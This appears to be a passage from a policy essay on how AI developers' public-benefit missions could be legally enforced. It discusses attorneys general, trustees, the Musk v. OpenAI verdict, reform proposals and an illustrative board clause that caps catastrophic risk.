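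An official who can enforce an agreement can usually agree to change it. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreements with it. The attorneys general would have a respectable reason to agree, because a higher valuation would give the Foundation more money for charity.

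Attorneys general also need to know what is going on inside a company. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much. But she thinks the 2025 terms protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier plan would have.

### Trustees and foundations

A body that appoints directors can remove them without proving that anyone broke the law. Loss of confidence is enough for Anthropic's trust to remove the directors it elects, and for OpenAI's Foundation to remove the company's whole board.

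But replacing a board takes time, and a model can be public within hours. Under OpenAI's safety policy, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision before any damage happens, which makes it a more useful enforcer than the power to dismiss directors. Anthropic's trust has no such veto. (OpenAI did scrap the release of a new model in late September 2026 amid security concerns, CNA reported, but did not credit the committee.)

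These bodies may also be reluctant to act. Aprill thinks it is hard for Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Paul Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can warn the Foundation about a decision, but he can't make his colleagues there act.

### Why the public usually can't sue

Section 365(b) gives members of the public no claim against directors for neglecting the mission. Courts also usually require claimants to show an injury of their own, which is hard to do when the injury is a small risk of catastrophe shared by everyone.

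An AI developer may affect billions of people who want different things from it. If all of them could sue, one might ask a judge to delay a model because it could help a terrorist, and another might ask for its immediate release because it could help treat her illness. Rivals could sue just to slow the company down. These are reasons to choose an enforcer carefully, but they don't justify having none.

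### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The best-known private attempt to enforce an AI developer's mission failed in May 2026 without a ruling on whether anyone had betrayed that mission. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI. His lawsuit accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity" by turning it into a moneymaking business, and Microsoft of helping them.

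The two claims that mattered most for the mission were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk alleged that the defendants had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose and had kept gains they were not entitled to. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported.

OpenAI answered that Musk's donations had not been specific enough to create a charitable trust. It also pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the business, worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The stake is a good answer to the charge that somebody robbed the charity but a poor one to the charge that it abandoned its purpose, because a charity can grow richer while doing something its donors never intended.

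After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. They found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

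The case therefore did not settle what OpenAI's directors owed to the mission, and it left the law on standing much as it was. A large donor reached trial, but no court decided that the donations had created a trust he could enforce, and a person who had given nothing would have had a weaker case. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

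Musk was unusual in having ample money and a rival company. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. His complaint could have been correct even if that was his motive, but a private enforcer with such a motive might settle the case on terms that do the public no good.

The time limit for suing is a problem for any claim of this kind, because a mission usually erodes over several years. A claimant may have too little evidence at the first sign of change, but may miss the deadline by waiting for proof.

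Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026), and appeal judges seldom overturn findings of fact. It is unclear whether Musk has filed it. The appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described in July is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

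### Which reforms would rank interests?

| Reform | What it would change | Does it rank interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities claims and shareholder campaigns | Pressure to keep existing promises | No |
| Mandatory board safety committee | Who advises the board | No |
| Independent outside overseers | Who can overrule the company | Only if their standards do |
| Measurable benefit goals | What the company reports | No |
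| European rules on company structure | Public authorities' access and votes | Not by themselves |
| A safety override in British directors' duties | What directors may decide | Yes |

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report on enforcing AI companies' missions, compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have very different legal structures. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published it on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lévesque concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", largely because AI costs so much that they must keep raising money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

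Her comparison is good evidence that structure alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence that structure makes no difference, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary company.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put a mission above profit. But in *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) also sees new ways to apply pressure through shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law requires of listed companies. Campaigners can use both without waiting for new legislation.

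Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. If a listed developer falsely claimed to test whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue. But a company that openly announces a reckless policy hasn't misled investors, so this law wouldn't stop it. Activist shareholders at Anthropic would also struggle to outvote its founders, though embarrassing the founders could sometimes be effective.

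Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) proposes amending state company law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, and would resemble the audit committees of listed companies. It would commission regular audits and recommend a compliance system to the full board. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could list candidates on its website.

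This would bring expertise to boards that lack it. But the committee would study AI's risks "to the corporation", and Fan and Nguyen want safety to be a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". The committee would therefore have no clear reason to care about damage beyond what the company could pay for. It would also be weaker than OpenAI's committee, because it could only make recommendations. And the venture capitalists who keep the list may not favour candidates willing to delay a product.

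Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for an outside body that can bind an AI company, chooses its own members and has money the company can't take back. It would publish its decisions and apply standards that the company can't change for convenience. Such a body could enforce a priority for long-term public interests if its standards included one. However, it would need to decide before a model's release, because a developer can't recall a model that criminals have already copied, whereas Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post weeks later.

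Measurable goals would help outsiders see whether a company pursues its mission at all. Delaware requires no independent audit of a public benefit corporation's progress, and experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. A law could require audits and publication. But companies may choose goals that are easy to measure. For example, anyone can check whether Anthropic keeps its pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but that doesn't show whether its models are safe. Better measures would include how often a company skipped a planned safety test, or how long its agents ran without monitoring.

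Groza's European proposals would regulate company structure directly. An official observer would only add information. A golden share could give a public authority a veto, but a government that wanted faster military AI might use it to make a company move faster. The EU's Court of Justice has also struck down several golden shares for restricting the free movement of capital, so a European government would have to limit its veto to a narrow purpose such as public security.

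Parliament has a simple way to write a ranking into British law. Under section 172, directors' duty to members already gives way to rules protecting creditors, and Parliament could add a provision under which that duty also gives way when a decision carries more than a stated risk of catastrophe. Adding public safety to the list of matters directors must have regard to under section 172 would change little, because directors would still decide how much weight to give it. Like the Dutch professors' proposed duty towards society, it would make boards consider the public without requiring them to put it first.

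That would be a real priority, though shareholders would still be almost the only people able to enforce it unless Parliament named someone else. It would also apply only to British companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent could move dangerous work to a subsidiary outside Britain.

### Choices in drafting a ranked duty

The drafters first have to choose which decisions the duty covers. It should obviously cover release, but it should also cover training and internal use. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and much of that work would happen before any customer saw a model. The duty should also cover keeping a model running after something has gone wrong, because otherwise a board could comply by making no decision. A list of events is easier to apply than OpenAI's undefined category of safety and security issues.

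The duty should protect a much narrower interest than "the long-term public interest", such as preventing deaths and very large losses among people outside the company. These harms are relatively easy to define, and nearly everyone wants to prevent them. A duty this narrow would miss some serious harms, such as a government using AI to suppress its opponents. Drafters could add those, but judges and directors would then argue about politics.

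The trigger can combine an event with a limit on risk. A planned release, for example, would oblige the board to collect evidence, and the release could go ahead only if the risk was within the limit. The written record should include the risk estimate, who made it, the range of expert opinion, the safer options and any objections from staff. Delaware stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect certain board papers, so a good record would help them as well as a court.

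The wrong standard of review could easily make the priority ineffective. If judges upheld every decision that a sensible person might make, as they do under section 365, they would protect nearly any board that had read a report. If they decided for themselves how dangerous a model was, they would be doing work they have little training for. They could instead check strictly that independent experts had estimated the danger and that the board had stayed under the limit, but accept the estimate itself unless it was plainly unreasonable.

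Trustees could enforce the priority and know the company well, but they may be too close to its founders. A public official is more independent but may know less about the company or have political reasons to hold back. Letting either of them act is safer than relying on only one. The Dutch inquiry procedure already gives the advocate general a comparable role. A charter probably can't give a state official the power to sue, so that power would have to come from a statute or an agreement like OpenAI's.

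The main remedy should be a court order that stops the decision, since damages come too late. Drafters must also decide when directors are personally liable. If an honest mistake could ruin them, directors would approve almost nothing. Holding them personally liable only for hiding or falsifying evidence would be enough to protect the record without making them afraid to approve decisions.

### An illustrative clause

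The following wording is only an illustration. Its numbers are arbitrary, and no company or legislature has adopted it.

> 1. The board must approve every major training run, each new model's first internal use and release, and the continued use of any model after a serious safety failure.
> 2. Before each decision, assessors with no financial interest in the company must estimate in writing how much it would add to the risk of a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $100 billion of damage.
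> 3. The board may not let the total added risk exceed 0.2% in any twelve months. Below that limit, it must choose the safer option unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided.
> 4. The attorney general or the company's safety trustees may ask a court to suspend a decision that breaches this clause. Stockholders may not waive the clause.

In the earlier release example, the clause forbids immediate release, which carries a risk of 0.30%. If the company has used no more than half of its yearly limit, the board may release after three months, when the risk is 0.10%. The board does not have to wait a year, because the exception for grossly disproportionate costs again applies.

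### Ways around the clause

The clause doesn't say who appoints the assessors. If managers choose them and decide whether to rehire them, the assessors have a reason to produce low estimates, even though they own no shares. The safety trustees should appoint them.

A company could also stop releasing "new models" and instead issue a long series of updates. A definition based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid than one based on its name. The clause should also cover models that the company hands to a subsidiary or business partner.

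The word "adds" raises a harder problem. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, assessors could reasonably find that another one adds little risk. But if they may also count models that competitors will probably release next month, each developer can excuse itself by pointing to the others. Assessors should therefore count only models that are already available.

The clause binds the board, but the board may not know what is happening. The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident might not have called it a "serious safety failure" either. The company would need to define that phrase and require staff to report such failures to the trustees.

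Even if stockholders can't waive the clause, they might still amend the charter or move the company to another state. Either step should require the trustees' consent, though a legislature could still change the law.

### Would it make the company too cautious?

A yearly limit of 0.2% allows two models that each add 0.10%. If training and internal use add another 0.05% per model, the second model breaks the limit. A developer that now releases several models a year might have to choose among them, even if all were useful. This may be reasonable for a company that is risking other people's lives, but a legislature that set the limit too low would ban most frontier development without saying so.

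The limit also leaves out the lives that a model could save. Suppose a model would help end a pandemic and save 10,000 people, but carries a 0.3% risk of a disaster that kills a million. The expected loss is 3,000 lives, so on average release would save more people than it killed, but the clause would still forbid it. An exception for emergencies could fix this if a public health authority, rather than the company, decided what counted as an emergency.

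Sometimes the assessors will have no good basis for a number, as Anterola and colleagues found with biological weapons. Barring the board from approving anything without a number would stop work on many advanced models, but letting it go ahead would exempt one of the worst dangers from the clause. As a fallback, the clause could let the board proceed once a model had passed a test for dangerous abilities or had safeguards that the assessors specified in advance.

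Lawsuits would also cause some delay. In the release example, waiting three months costs $0.8 billion, or about $9 million a day, so a ten-day suspension while a judge read the papers would cost roughly $90 million. Such suspensions are tolerable if they are rare, which is a good reason not to let competitors bring these cases.

The clause makes no exception for a company that is running out of money. If a board could save the business only by exceeding the limit, it would have to let the business fail, because safety would not come first if the board could exceed the limit whenever the company needed revenue. The company's creditors might then sell the model to a less careful buyer, so the law would also have to bind whoever took over the model.
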